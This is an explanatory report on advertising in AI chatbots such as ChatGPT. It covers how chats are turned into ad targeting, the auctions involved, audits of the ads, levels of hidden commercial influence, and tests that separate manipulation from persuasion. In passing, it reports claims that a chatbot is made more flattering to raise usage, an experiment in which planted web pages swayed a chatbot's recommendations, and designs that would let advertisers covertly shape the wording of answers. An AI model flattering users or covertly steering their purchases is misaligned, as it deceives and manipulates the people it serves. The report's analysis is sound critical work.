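# Persuasion and manipulation in advertising built on chatbot conversations

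## What chatbot advertising is and why people fear manipulation

Chatbot advertising means showing people ads during a conversation with an AI chatbot, or choosing ads for them based on what they wrote there. A chatbot is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, that answers questions and holds conversations in ordinary language. Several companies experimented with such ads from 2023, but the business grew quickly only in 2026, after OpenAI opened ChatGPT to advertisers. Critics fear that companies will use their records of people's worries and plans to manipulate those people into buying things. Defenders reply that ads keep a useful tool free, and that the ads now on sale are kept separate from the chatbot's answers.

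### What the ads look like

Most chatbot ads today are separate ads, which are labelled and appear beside or below the answer. In a mock-up from OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), a user asks for help with a potluck dinner. ChatGPT gives planning tips, and a sponsored listing for an enchilada kit, with a price and a cooking time, appears below them, set apart from the text. The first real ads appeared in February 2026 as a sponsored link with small graphics at the bottom of the chat. In *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, Battelle (2026) thought they looked harmless enough, but he noted that Google and Facebook had started in much the same way and expected the successors to make Instagram look tame.

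Promotion can also occur inside the answer, when commercial influence affects the wording, selection or order of what the chatbot says. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* gives the example of someone who plans a holiday with an AI agent and is recommended a hotel chain. The traveller cannot tell from the answer whether the chain suits them best or the AI company is paid for every mention.

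No major company says it sells advertising inside a chatbot's answers. In *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, Qiu and Mei (2026) reviewed the main services' public documentation as of May 2026. They found labelled ads outside the answer, but no service that disclosed an auction for space in the generated text. Academic researchers have already designed such auctions, including some in which advertisers bid for influence over individual words or passages. Answers can also promote products without a paying advertiser, because a company can favour its own products and outside sellers can write their product descriptions to sway the model.

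Some newer formats fall between the two, because the ad is separate from the chatbot's own answer but can also hold a conversation. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) pictured a listing for holiday cottages that the user could question before booking. Google has announced a similar format, a chat agent built with Gemini that sits inside the ad, so that a student comparing universities can click and get answers based on one university's website.

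### Who does what, as of December 2026

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, showing them to logged-in adults on the Free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. More expensive plans have no ads. Eight more countries followed by mid-August, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced another 31 for later that month. By 21 October, the ads had reached 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The ad format has also changed. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) describes a visual ad that appears while ChatGPT generates an image, and Schoon's *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (2026) describes a test of ads shown during the processing time between prompts.

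The information OpenAI uses to choose an ad depends on the country and the user's settings, according to its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In the American test, OpenAI used the topic of the conversation, past chats and earlier reactions to ads. These were personalised ads, because they were chosen using information about the particular person. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) described an arrangement that left out past chats and memories. An ad that depends only on the current conversation is called contextual.

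In October 2024, Google announced ads for AI Overviews, the written summaries in its search results, according to Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots*. By May 2026, it was placing them above and below the summaries, and in some markets within them. AI Mode, a version of search that works more like a chatbot, also carries ads. In October 2026, Google changed its privacy policy so that insights from a user's Gmail, Photos and Drive could shape AI Mode ads, as Osmundson reported in *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads* (2026). This happens only if the user connects those accounts, according to Slashdot's *Google Says Gmail and Photos Data Shared with AI Search* (2026).

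The Gemini app still has no ads, but it probably will soon. Google's head of ads denied any current plans in December 2025, but by April 2026 its chief business officer was open to the idea. In late 2026, a job listing appeared for an engineering director to build ads into the app, using models that combine clues from several messages to detect when someone might want to buy something. Dergarabedian (2026), in *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats*, read the listing as a breach of Google's public commitments. Horne (2026), in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*, called the ads increasingly likely but unconfirmed. Horne's more careful reading fits better, because Google had denied having current plans but had not promised to keep ads out.

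EMARKETER's *Google’s eyes long-rumored Gemini ad debut* reports that Microsoft's Copilot has shown sponsored listings below its answers since 2023 and that Amazon is testing ads in its shopping chatbot, Rufus. Qiu and Mei describe how four chatbot services handled advertising in May 2026. Copilot used the whole current session to trigger an ad, and introduced the ad with a line explaining its connection to the conversation. Meta disclosed no paid placements inside Meta AI, but it may use what people tell Meta AI to personalise ads on its other services, so a person could see no ads in the chat and later see ads based on it on Instagram. Perplexity, an AI search company that had tested ads in 2024, sold goods through product cards and stated that advertisers could not pay to appear among related products. Anthropic promised that its chatbot, Claude, would carry no sponsored links, no answers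 shaped by advertisers and no product placements that the user had not asked for.

### What people tell a chatbot

Search keywords and browsing history can expose private matters, but the company has to guess at the reasons behind them. In a chat, people often give the reasons themselves. Someone who searches for cheap flights to Lisbon reveals a destination, but she may also tell a chatbot that she hopes the trip will mend her marriage and that she will be paying for it on credit. OpenAI tells advertisers that, instead of typing keywords, people explain what they want to accomplish, what matters to them and what constraints they face. Conversational data means what people tell the chatbot, together with the memories and inferences that the company draws from it.

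In a New York Times essay reprinted by DT Next, Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in the week the ads began, offered an explanation for why people tell chatbots personal things. She wrote that users were talking to a voice that adapted to them, and that they believed, at least in part, that it had no ulterior agenda. This is an insider's observation, given without survey evidence, but OpenAI hardly disputes it. The company also writes that people trust ChatGPT with important and personal tasks.

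A chatbot gives advice as well as taking in what people say. OpenAI tells advertisers that ChatGPT can help people frame a decision, set criteria and understand the alternatives. Schneier on Security warns that a system that can answer a person's particular doubts can influence them more than a fixed page of text can, much as talking with an author differs from reading the textbook.

### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

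Suppose a man wants to borrow his sister's car. If he tells her that the trains are on strike and offers to fill the tank, he is using persuasion, which means changing what someone believes or does through communication. It is rational persuasion because he offers what he takes to be good reasons. If he instead waits for an evening when she feels guilty about forgetting his birthday, and mentions the birthday just before he asks, most people would call that manipulation. Philosophers dispute the exact definition, but here it means influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people usually think objectionable. It would be coercion if he threatened to tell their parents about her debts unless she handed over the keys.

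Ads seldom coerce anyone, so the dispute over chatbots is about the line between persuasion and manipulation. The brother who brings up the birthday says nothing false, but he uses what he knows about his sister and chooses his moment. A company with years of someone's chats is well placed to do both.

### Hitzig's argument

Hitzig does not object to advertising itself, and writes that AI is expensive to run and that ads can be a critical source of revenue. But over several years, she argues, users have built up an archive of their medical fears, relationship problems and beliefs about God and the afterlife. Ads built on that archive create a potential for manipulation that, in her view, nobody yet has the tools to understand, let alone prevent. OpenAI has promised to label the ads, keep them at the bottom of answers and not let them influence the answers. Hitzig expected OpenAI to keep those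 promises in the first version but doubts it will in later ones, because the company is building a business with strong incentives to override its own rules.

Hitzig points to Facebook as a precedent. In its early years, the company promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes. It later dropped the votes, and the US Federal Trade Commission found that privacy changes presented as giving users more control had given them less. Hitzig suspects that OpenAI's commitments have begun to erode in a similar way. She cites reports that the company optimizes ChatGPT for daily active users, probably by making it more flattering, and she fears that this makes people more dependent on it. She argues that there are alternatives to exploitative ads and tools reserved for the rich, and she proposes other ways to fund and govern the service.

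Some parts of this argument are stronger than others. Both sides agree that people confide in ChatGPT. The Facebook comparison shows that promises of this kind can fail under commercial pressure, but one company's history is weak evidence of how likely that is at another. The point about daily users is the weakest, since it rests on press reports and a guess about the method. OpenAI's published pledge is also narrower than Hitzig's paraphrase. The company says that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, but it could keep that pledge and still try to increase daily visits.

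Events since February give her partial support. OpenAI has added ads that appear while users wait, tools for targeting audiences, and bidding aimed at sales and other results. It also began to allow some health and finance ads, and by August it had changed its ad rules four times since March, according to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. None of this clearly breaks OpenAI's principles. It originally promised to keep ads away from conversations about sensitive topics such as health, which is a separate matter from what advertisers may sell. The programme has expanded quickly, but nothing OpenAI has published withdraws its central pledge about answers.

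### The case for the ads

OpenAI published five principles on 16 January 2026, before any ad ran:

- Mission alignment: advertising is there to make AI more accessible.
- Answer independence: ads do not influence answers, and they are always separate and clearly labelled.
- Conversation privacy: OpenAI keeps chats private from advertisers and never sells them users' data.
- Choice and control: users can turn off personalisation, clear the data used for ads, and always have some way to avoid ads, including a paid plan.
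- Long-term value: OpenAI does not optimise for time spent, and puts trust and user experience ahead of revenue.

The main argument for ads in chatbots is that they widen access. More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, and ads help pay for a free version with fewer limits. Hitzig accepts that this argument has force, since top subscriptions to the leading chatbots cost $200 to $250 a month. Free plan users can also turn ads off in exchange for fewer free messages a day. OpenAI further argues that people often come to ChatGPT while comparing options, when a relevant ad may show them something useful they would not have found, perhaps from a small firm. Qiu and Mei, who are wary of the industry, accept that people with limited attention can benefit from a system that shows them suitable products. OpenAI also says that advertisers see only totals such as views and clicks, never the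 chats.

The need for revenue justifies having ads, but it does not by itself justify using past chats, because contextual ads bring in revenue too. Keeping chats from advertisers stops a shop from reading someone's confessions, but those confessions can still affect which ad appears because OpenAI does the matching. Keeping answers independent of ads would remove the form of influence that critics fear most, but outsiders have to take OpenAI's word that it does this. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* objects that users have no way to audit whether a response leans towards one product.

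In March 2026 OpenAI reported that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them, but it gave no figures. One would expect steady trust whether the ads were harmless or worked by hidden influence, which a person is not aware of and could not easily become aware of.

### How to measure an influence

Sales figures cannot settle the argument either, because ChatGPT shows ads for hiking boots to people who are already asking about hiking, and some of them would have bought boots anyway. In a randomised experiment, researchers choose at random who sees the ad. With enough people, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, so a difference in what they do afterwards comes from the ad. That difference is called the treatment effect. If 20% of the people who don't see the ad buy boots and 25% of those who see it do, the effect is 5 percentage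 points.

Qiu and Mei write the same idea in symbols for a chatbot. Let x be a product, u the user's preferences, c the conversation, and π some commercial intervention in how the chatbot produces its output. The effect of π is then

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

The first term is the probability that the chatbot recommends x, or that the user chooses it, when the company intervenes. The second is the same probability when the company does not intervene. The word "do" means that someone set the condition on purpose, as in an experiment, rather than just observing it.

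The companies' own success stories tend to leave out what the same people would have done without the ad. Microsoft told EMARKETER that Copilot's ads had raised click-through rates by 153% compared with traditional search, and OpenAI mentions an online shop that earned back three times what it spent on ads, but neither figure includes this comparison. Even a sound estimate of an ad's causal effect measures only how much the ad influenced people, not whether it manipulated them, since honest and useful advice may well persuade more buyers than a trick.

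Someone who has to judge a particular system therefore needs answers to several questions:

- What did the company know about the user, and how did that lead to this ad?
- Which test separates manipulation from persuasion, and how does this ad fare under it?
- How much does the promotion change what people buy, compared with no promotion at all?
- How much of that change depends on personal data, when a contextual ad might have done as well?
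- Do many small influences, over months of conversation, shift what people believe?
- Do users notice the promotion, and can they resist it once they do?
- Which safeguards would still hold when the company could earn more by loosening them?

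## Tracing how a conversation becomes an advertisement

To judge an ad, we need to know what the company knew about the user and how that led to the ad. ChatGPT is a good case because OpenAI publishes separate guides to its ads for users and advertisers, and described the engineering in October 2026. For example, the woman flying to Lisbon has told ChatGPT that the trip may mend her marriage and that she will pay for it on credit. Before a hotel ad appears under an answer about where to stay, OpenAI's software turns her chat into search queries, collects ads that might suit the chat and holds an auction among them.

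### What the system reads

OpenAI's user guide, *Ads in ChatGPT*, lists three things that can affect an ad whatever the user's settings: the current chat, her general location and her language. If she turns on ad personalisation, OpenAI can also use the ads she has hidden or engaged with and a list of topics it associates with her. A second switch covers past chats and memory, the facts ChatGPT has saved about her.

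| Where | Setting | What can affect the choice of ad |
|---|---|---|
| United States, since 9 February 2026 | Both switches on | Current chat, location, language, ad history, topics, past chats and memory |
| United States | Personalisation on, past chats and memory off | Current chat, location, language, ad history and topics |
| United States | Personalisation off | Current chat, location and language |
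| European Economic Area and Switzerland, as of October 2026 | Personalised ads not yet offered | Current chat, location and language |

Accounts of the system disagree partly because of the regional difference in the last row. A description that leaves out past chats and memories, like Pogorelec's, fits the European version but not the American one with both switches on. OpenAI says personalised ads are "not initially available" in Europe, so this may change. On 11 August 2026, OpenAI launched ads in Britain, which is outside the European Economic Area, and in Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. The guide makes no exception for these five countries, which suggests that their users can get personalised ads, although OpenAI says only that the signals depend on the country and the user's settings.

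Even an ad based on the current chat can draw on older information. If ChatGPT remembers that the woman is short of money, it may suggest cheap neighbourhoods even if she hasn't mentioned money in this chat, and software that reads the answer would detect that sign of her finances. OpenAI seems to have anticipated this, since it lists "personalized model responses" among the data it uses only when personalisation is on.

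OpenAI is less clear about sensitive topics. It doesn't place ads near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics, and it never gives advertisers sensitive information. But these rules only cover where ads appear and what advertisers receive. They don't settle whether something a user said about her depression in March could help OpenAI choose an ad for her in a chat about recipes in June.

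Advertisers can also use their own information. According to Jon Loomer's *Custom Audiences Come to ChatGPT Ads*, a business can upload a file of email addresses or phone numbers, and OpenAI matches them to its users. The business can then show its ads only to those people, or to everyone except them. It can upload the addresses hashed, meaning that a formula has turned each one into a fixed string of characters. Hashing hides an address from anyone who doesn't already have it, but OpenAI can apply the same formula to its users' addresses and look for identical strings. If the woman once booked a room with a hotel chain, the chain could use this to find her in ChatGPT.

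Small shops may not be able to do the same. When Loomer tried a list, OpenAI told him that it matched no users and was too small, and he suspected that the minimum was 100,000. Customer lists also seem to conflict with OpenAI's statement to users that it chooses ads using "information that stays within ChatGPT". Elsewhere the guide mentions advertisers' "targeting selections", but few readers would guess that these could include a hotel's mailing list.

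### From the chat to a shortlist

Advertisers supply a headline, a short description, an image and a link. They can also add what OpenAI calls context hints, which describe the conversations where their product might be useful. A hotel might write "couples planning a city break". OpenAI explains in its guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, that hints help with matching but do not work like exact keywords and guarantee nothing.

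EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarises OpenAI's October account of what happens next:

1. Software turns the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. An index finds ads whose numbers lie close to those of the conversation. It settles for near matches, because checking every ad would take too long.
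3. A language model trained for the purpose interprets the chat and nominates candidates.
4. Filters check each candidate for eligibility, relevance and engagement. Others apply OpenAI's policies and the advertiser's targeting, manage budgets and remove duplicates.
5. An auction decides which ad wins and what it costs.
6. A last check can hold back an ad that is inappropriate or that arrives too late to show.

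The model in the third step distinguishes this process from older search advertising, which relied mostly on the user's own keywords. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes the model as interpreting what someone wants over several turns of conversation. The woman may never type "hotel", but if she asks whether Alfama is noisy at night, the model can infer that she needs somewhere to stay.

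In the fourth step, relevance means that an ad fits the subject of the chat, while engagement usually means that people click or otherwise respond, whether for good reasons or bad. Two hotels may suit the woman equally well, but one may have a headline about saving your relationship that gets more clicks from people in her position. That hotel has an advantage if OpenAI gives weight to predicted responses. It probably does, since it says that it selects ads on "expected relevance and outcomes", but it doesn't say how much weight it gives them.

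*OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (Southern, 2026) reports that advertisers cannot see the queries the system writes, and that OpenAI has no plans to report results prompt by prompt. This protects users, because the queries would tell advertisers a good deal about their conversations. But it also means an advertiser may not know when its ad exploits someone's troubles. Users can open a menu on an ad to learn why they are seeing it, but only OpenAI can trace the whole path from conversation to ad.

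### How the auction ranks the ads

OpenAI tells advertisers that it uses a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". Each advertiser sets the most it will pay, either per click or per thousand showings, and OpenAI suggests starting at $3 to $5 a click. Suppose three hotels want to appear under the woman's chat, and each hotel's score is its bid multiplied by a relevance rating between 0 and 1.

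| Hotel | Bid per click | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $4.00 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| B | $2.50 | 0.9 | 2.25 |
| C | $3.00 | 0.6 | 1.80 |

Hotel B wins, although its $2.50 bid was the lowest. In a second-price auction, the winner pays only the lowest bid that would have kept it ahead of the runner-up. Hotel A, the runner-up, scored 2.00, and B's relevance is 0.9, so B pays 2.00 ÷ 0.9, or about $2.22, if the woman clicks. This rule encourages honest bidding, because B would have paid the same price if it had bid $2.40 and would have lost a click it wanted if it had bid much less.

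The example is made up, and OpenAI's real formula may differ, but it shows where personal information matters. Suppose OpenAI learns from the woman's past chats that she likes old buildings, and raises the relevance of A, a converted convent, from 0.5 to 0.6. A's score rises to 2.40, so it now wins and pays 2.25 ÷ 0.6, or $3.75. No advertiser has changed its bid or learned anything about her, yet she sees a different hotel and OpenAI earns more from a click. She may also be better off, if she would prefer the convent, but a fact about her loneliness could change the ranking in the same way.

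OpenAI has changed how it describes the ranking of ads. It first told users that if several advertisers competed, it would show the one most relevant to the chat first. By October, its user guide listed both relevance and advertisers' bids as factors. The top ad is therefore no longer necessarily the one OpenAI thinks fits best. Nothing is wrong with weighing bids, since nearly all search advertising does it.

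Google and Microsoft haven't set up separate auctions for their AI products, according to Qiu and Mei. Both draw on existing advertising campaigns, including automated ones in which the advertiser supplies a goal, a budget and some material, and Google's or Microsoft's software decides where to show the ad. A hotel's ad could therefore appear in an AI summary even if the hotel never asked for it to be shown there.

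### Where the ad appears

A separate model from the one that answers questions writes a neutral introduction for the winning ad. The ad normally appears below the answer. OpenAI is also testing ads that appear while an image is being generated and disappear when it is finished. Another test, reported in MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT*, puts several advertisers in one block, which at least lets the user compare them.

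OpenAI keeps the ad software separate from the software that writes answers, so a fault in the ad software doesn't delay a reply. By default, ChatGPT doesn't have access to the ads. If the woman asks whether the hotel is any good, ChatGPT can't identify the hotel until she shares the ad through its menu. This arrangement makes it harder for ad content to end up in an answer, but proving that answers are free of commercial influence would require testing the answers themselves.

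OpenAI doesn't show ads in Temporary Chats, which leave no trace in memory, or to accounts that it believes belong to someone under 18. To protect minors from ads, it estimates a user's age from the general topics of their conversations, the age they gave, how old the account is and the times of day they use it.

### What happens after a click

A click takes the woman to the hotel's website. OpenAI doesn't send the hotel her chat, but the hotel can still infer something about it from the click. Advertisers can add a tracking code to the link, and the code stays attached when someone clicks. A hotel could run one group of ads with a hint about honeymoons and another with a hint about couples going through a difficult time, each with its own code. If the woman arrives with the second code, the hotel can guess why OpenAI showed her that ad. OpenAI might reject such a campaign, and the guess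 may be wrong because hints only loosely guide the matching.

Advertisers' sites also send information back to OpenAI. i-SCOOP describes a conversion pixel, an invisible script on the advertiser's site that reports when a visitor views a page, leaves contact details, starts a trial, subscribes or places an order. Advertisers can ask OpenAI to optimize a campaign for purchases while still paying per click. To do that well, OpenAI needs to predict who will buy, and the pixel's reports give it examples to learn from.

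This feedback could make a system manipulative without anyone intending it. If people bought more expensive trips when they were upset, software designed to increase purchases could start showing luxury hotels to upset people because that had worked before. There is no evidence that ChatGPT does this, and some of the feedback could discourage it. Users can hide an ad or report it as misleading, and OpenAI reviews the reports. But users hide ads they find unwelcome, and someone who doesn't notice an ad's influence would have no reason to hide it.

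In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test in which clicking an ad opens a conversation with a "Sponsored Agent", a chatbot that speaks for the business. This changes the privacy arrangement because advertisers can see what users write to the agent. If the woman explains about her marriage again, the hotel can read it.

OpenAI says that clicking or hiding an ad adds nothing to ChatGPT's memory. But if she shares the ad with ChatGPT and asks about it, that conversation joins her chat history, and later chats can refer to it if she has that setting on. She can delete her ad history and topics at any time without deleting her chats. OpenAI then stops using the deleted data and removes it from its servers within 30 days.

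### What outside tests have found

OpenAI's documents describe how the system should work, but outsiders have to create accounts and collect the ads to find out what it does. Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa did this for *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, published on 5 August 2026. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, by three of the four, later discussed who sees the ads. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the researchers set up 91 simulated accounts representing people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-up. The accounts sent 335 different prompts over more than 127,000 conversations and received 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers.

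Retailers and companies in the information sector placed about 57% of the ads. Most ads promoted a company rather than a particular product, and all were clearly separate from the answers. There were fewer than three ads for every hundred conversations.

Surprisingly, accounts from poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to see ads, whatever their race. For each extra $1,000 of median household income, the odds of seeing an ad were about 2% lower. This difference compounds, so if the pattern holds across the whole income range, an account from a neighbourhood $50,000 richer would have only a little over a third of the odds. The researchers found no significant difference by race, but warned that their sample was too small to rule one out.

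The researchers could not say why income mattered. Advertisers may have targeted certain areas, or the simulated accounts may have had different kinds of conversation. General location is another possible explanation, because OpenAI uses it even with personalisation switched off and it is closely linked to income. The finding doesn't show that OpenAI targets poor people, or that the ads influenced anyone. Simulated accounts have no money or worries, so an audit like this can show who receives ads but not how the ads affect them.

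A larger commercial study, *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (Deda, 2026), analysed 50,006 prompts in the United States for SE Ranking, which sells search marketing tools. About a quarter of the prompts produced an ad, far more than in the academic audit, probably because every prompt concerned something that people buy. About one ad in seven did not match the topic of the prompt, which counts against the idea that OpenAI's system can read people's minds. However, these were isolated commercial questions, and a system with months of someone's chats may do better.

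Search Engine Land reported that ads appeared on 28.69% of healthcare prompts in ChatGPT, compared with 2.64% in Google's AI Mode. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's rule about health, which covers personal health conversations and may not apply to a question about which blood pressure monitor to buy. But someone who asks that question has often just had bad news from a doctor, so shopping questions are harder to separate from personal ones than the rule implies. Only 3.63% of the advertisers were also cited as a source in the answer above their ad, as one would expect if the systems that select ads and generate answers were separate.

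### Four places where influence can enter

ChatGPT's ads appear outside its answers, but a company could pay to influence people in less visible ways. Qiu and Mei sort these ways into four levels. Their formula measures commercial influence by how much an intervention changes P(x | u, c), the probability of product x given the user's preferences u and the context c. Each level changes that probability in a different way.

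The chance can refer to either the chatbot recommending the product or the user choosing it, and a separate ad can affect the second without affecting the first. If OpenAI keeps its promise about answers, the ad has no effect on what ChatGPT recommends, but it may still have a large effect on what the woman books.

**Product mentions.** At the first level, the company pays for a particular product to appear. The product could appear in a labelled box, as in ChatGPT now, or in the answer itself. It could also be a branded drink in a generated picture, or a paid software service in generated code, which might cost the user money for years.

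**Framing.** The second level promotes a kind of product or a way of seeing a problem, which Qiu and Mei write as X. Suppose someone asks why he is always tired. A chatbot could talk mostly about sleep and exercise or mostly about vitamin deficiency, and a company that sells supplements would prefer the second. The chance that he buys its brand depends on both steps:

P(x | u, c) = sum over X of P(x | X, u, c) × P(X | u, c)

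Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of people who read about vitamins buy the brand, compared with 5% of people who read about sleep. If the chatbot gives the vitamin answer a fifth of the time and the sleep answer otherwise, 10% of users buy the brand (0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5%). If payment raises the vitamin answer's share to three fifths, 20% do, which doubles the brand's customers. The chatbot could do this without naming the brand or saying anything false, so there would be no specific statement to label as an ad. Qiu and Mei expect trade associations and dominant companies to buy such influence, because they gain when a whole category grows.

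**Redirection of actions.** At the third level, the chatbot changes what the user does next, moving her from the context c to a new one, c′. It might suggest a link or follow-up question that leads towards a sale. Perplexity sold sponsored follow-up questions and has reportedly phased them out. The effect is stronger when an AI agent acts for the user. If the agent searches for hotels on Expedia, she never sees those listed only on Booking.com. OpenAI's Sponsored Agents arguably belong here too, since a click moves her from a general adviser to a seller's representative, though she can see the switch.

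**Long-term preferences.** The fourth level changes the user's preferences from u to u′. A chatbot that keeps mentioning one brand, or keeps treating comfort as worth the extra money, might gradually change what she wants. An agent's memory could have a similar effect, since one stored note that she likes a certain hotel chain would affect every later booking. Qiu and Mei acknowledge that direct evidence of companies doing this is limited.

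The later levels are harder to detect, but there is also less evidence for them. ChatGPT's ads already exist as a business at the first level, while most of the examples at the second and fourth are hypothetical. Qiu and Mei consider the later levels the most serious for people's autonomy. That may be right, but the levels are ranked by how hidden an influence is, not by how much harm it does. An open recommendation of a bad medicine could hurt someone far more than a slight, lasting fondness for a hotel chain.

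Framing also raises a problem for the formula, which compares the answer with what the chatbot would have said without the intervention. For a paid product mention, one can run the chatbot without the paid placement and compare the answers. But chatbots already favour some subjects because of how companies trained them, so there may be no neutral answer about tiredness to use for comparison. An outsider who notices that a chatbot often mentions vitamins can't tell whether someone paid for it. OpenAI could tell, because it can run its own system with and without the intervention.

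Outsiders can also influence a chatbot's answers without paying, by planting material on the web pages that many chatbots look up before they answer. In one experiment that Qiu and Mei describe, manipulated pages made Bing 2.5 times as likely to recommend a camera. The user sees much the same thing whoever is responsible, but Qiu and Mei propose a different remedy for each cause: disclosure for paid influence, competition law for self-promotion, and better security against outsiders.

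### Auctions over generated text

*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) groups the auctions researchers have designed for advertising within a chatbot's answer by what the advertiser bids on.

In one group of designs, advertisers bid on small pieces of text while the chatbot is writing. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Some designs let each advertiser supply its own probabilities and then blend them, giving more weight to higher bids. Suppose the answer has reached "a good place to stay is the". Hotel A's probabilities give its own name 80%, and hotel B's give A's name 10%. If A has bid twice as much as B, a simple weighted average gives A's name a probability of about 57%. The reader would see an ordinary sentence and no sign that two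 hotels had competed over it. Other designs in this group sell longer passages and retrieve an ad for each one based on its relevance and the bid.

The other group sells influence over a whole reply. In one version, advertisers state how much they would value each of several possible replies, and the mechanism factors in those values when choosing what the user sees. In another, they compete for space in a summary. Xu and colleagues object that bids on a whole reply are too coarse, because an answer about a trip may cover flights in one paragraph and hotels in the next. They also argue that both groups of mechanisms usually expose the user's prompts to advertisers, which would break OpenAI's current privacy promise.

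In their own design, the chatbot first writes a reply without ads. The auction then sells places between the reply's passages, without changing them, for labelled ads that the company has checked in advance. Advertisers don't see the conversation. They bid on broad "genres" such as airlines or hotels, and the company estimates how well each genre fits each place. If an airline bids $2.00 on its genre and a place after the paragraph on transport has a 60% fit with airlines, the bid is worth $1.20 there. A hotel chain's $6.00 bid, with a 10% fit, is worth only $0.60 there and would do better further down. Each winner pays according to how much value the other bidders lose because of its presence. In a simulation with 100,000 advertisers and 100 places, a laptop worked out the result in about 1.25 seconds.

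Broad genres protect privacy but discard information that advertisers could use. A budget airline wants to reach families on a tight budget, not executives, and a single genre for airlines doesn't separate the two groups. Xu and colleagues show that the error shrinks as the genres become narrower. However, narrow genres would also reveal more about anyone who clicks. The airline would learn more about a visitor who comes through "cheap flights for families" than about one who comes through "airlines".

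No company is known to use any of these designs, and OpenAI's October account describes ads that stay outside the reply. Public opinion may be part of the reason. When Xu and colleagues asked 48 people in April 2025 about ads in chatbot responses, two found them acceptable and 31 unacceptable, though the sample is too small to reveal much about users in general. There is still commercial interest, since one of the paper's two lead authors works for the Chinese shopping company Alibaba. A company that sold influence over individual words would leave few traces in the text, so outsiders would depend heavily on the company to disclose it.

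## Choosing a test that separates manipulation from persuasion

Once we know how a company came to show someone an ad, we still have to decide whether the ad manipulates her. The working definition used so far depends partly on what people usually find objectionable, so it won't settle a dispute between a company and its critics, who will disagree about what is objectionable.

Philosophers have proposed sharper definitions of manipulation since the late 1970s, and they mostly check them against cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten tactics someone might try after running out of good reasons to give another person, including charm, exaggeration, guilt, nagging, peer pressure and making the person doubt their own judgement. A good test should count most of these as manipulation, but not harmless acts such as dressing up for a job interview.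 However, as Jongepier and Klenk (2022) point out in *Online manipulation*, these verdicts come largely from philosophers in rich Western countries, and other people might judge the cases differently.

### Why the two obvious tests fail

Manipulation contrasts with rational persuasion, but defining it as influence that bypasses reason is too narrow, because ordinary manipulation works through people's thinking. When the brother mentions the forgotten birthday, his sister remembers it, feels that she owes him something and decides to lend him the car. Suppose instead that a cinema could flash "Drink Coke" on the screen too fast for anyone to notice, and this sent people to the kiosk without a thought. Subliminal messages probably don't work like this, but almost everyone would call it manipulation if they did. None of Irving's ten tactics bypasses Tonya's reason as completely as this, so a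 literal version of the test would count none of them as manipulation.

A looser test would count any influence that works by something other than reasons as manipulation, which is too broad. It would include graphic pictures of what smoking does, which can frighten smokers without telling them anything new, and appeals to the Golden Rule, which ask people to imagine how an action would feel from the other side. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, adds the example of a man who wears cologne on a date. He hopes his date will feel attracted to him, not that she will reflect on his choice of scent, yet few people would say he is manipulating her.

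We could repair the looser test by counting some emotions as rational, such as fear of lung cancer. But then we need to know which appeals to emotion are rational, which is nearly the question we began with. Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, thinks it is hopeless to contrast argument with other kinds of influence because they are so interwoven in practice.

Todd suggests that the cologne seems innocent because the man uses no special knowledge of his date's psychology and because both of them know the rules of dating. He thinks the first reason may also explain why ordinary marketing, which relies on general facts about people, typically falls short of manipulation. That reason wouldn't apply to an ad chosen from someone's past chats. But manipulation can't require special knowledge. Barnhill, in *You’re Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, describes a homeowner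 who bakes cookies before a viewing because the smell makes buyers keener. She counts this as manipulation even though it works on people in general, but she doesn't say the same of a bakery that puts fresh cookies in its open window. Todd's second reason fits these two cases better, since everyone expects a bakery to smell of baking.

### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) contains the best-known test in writing about technology. It defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. It matters whether the person could easily notice the influence, as well as whether she does.

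Arguments and threats work in the open, so testing for hidden influence clearly separates manipulation from both persuasion and coercion. Hiddenness also explains why manipulation seems to threaten people's control over their own choices. For example, a client can allow for a financial adviser's commission only if she knows about it.

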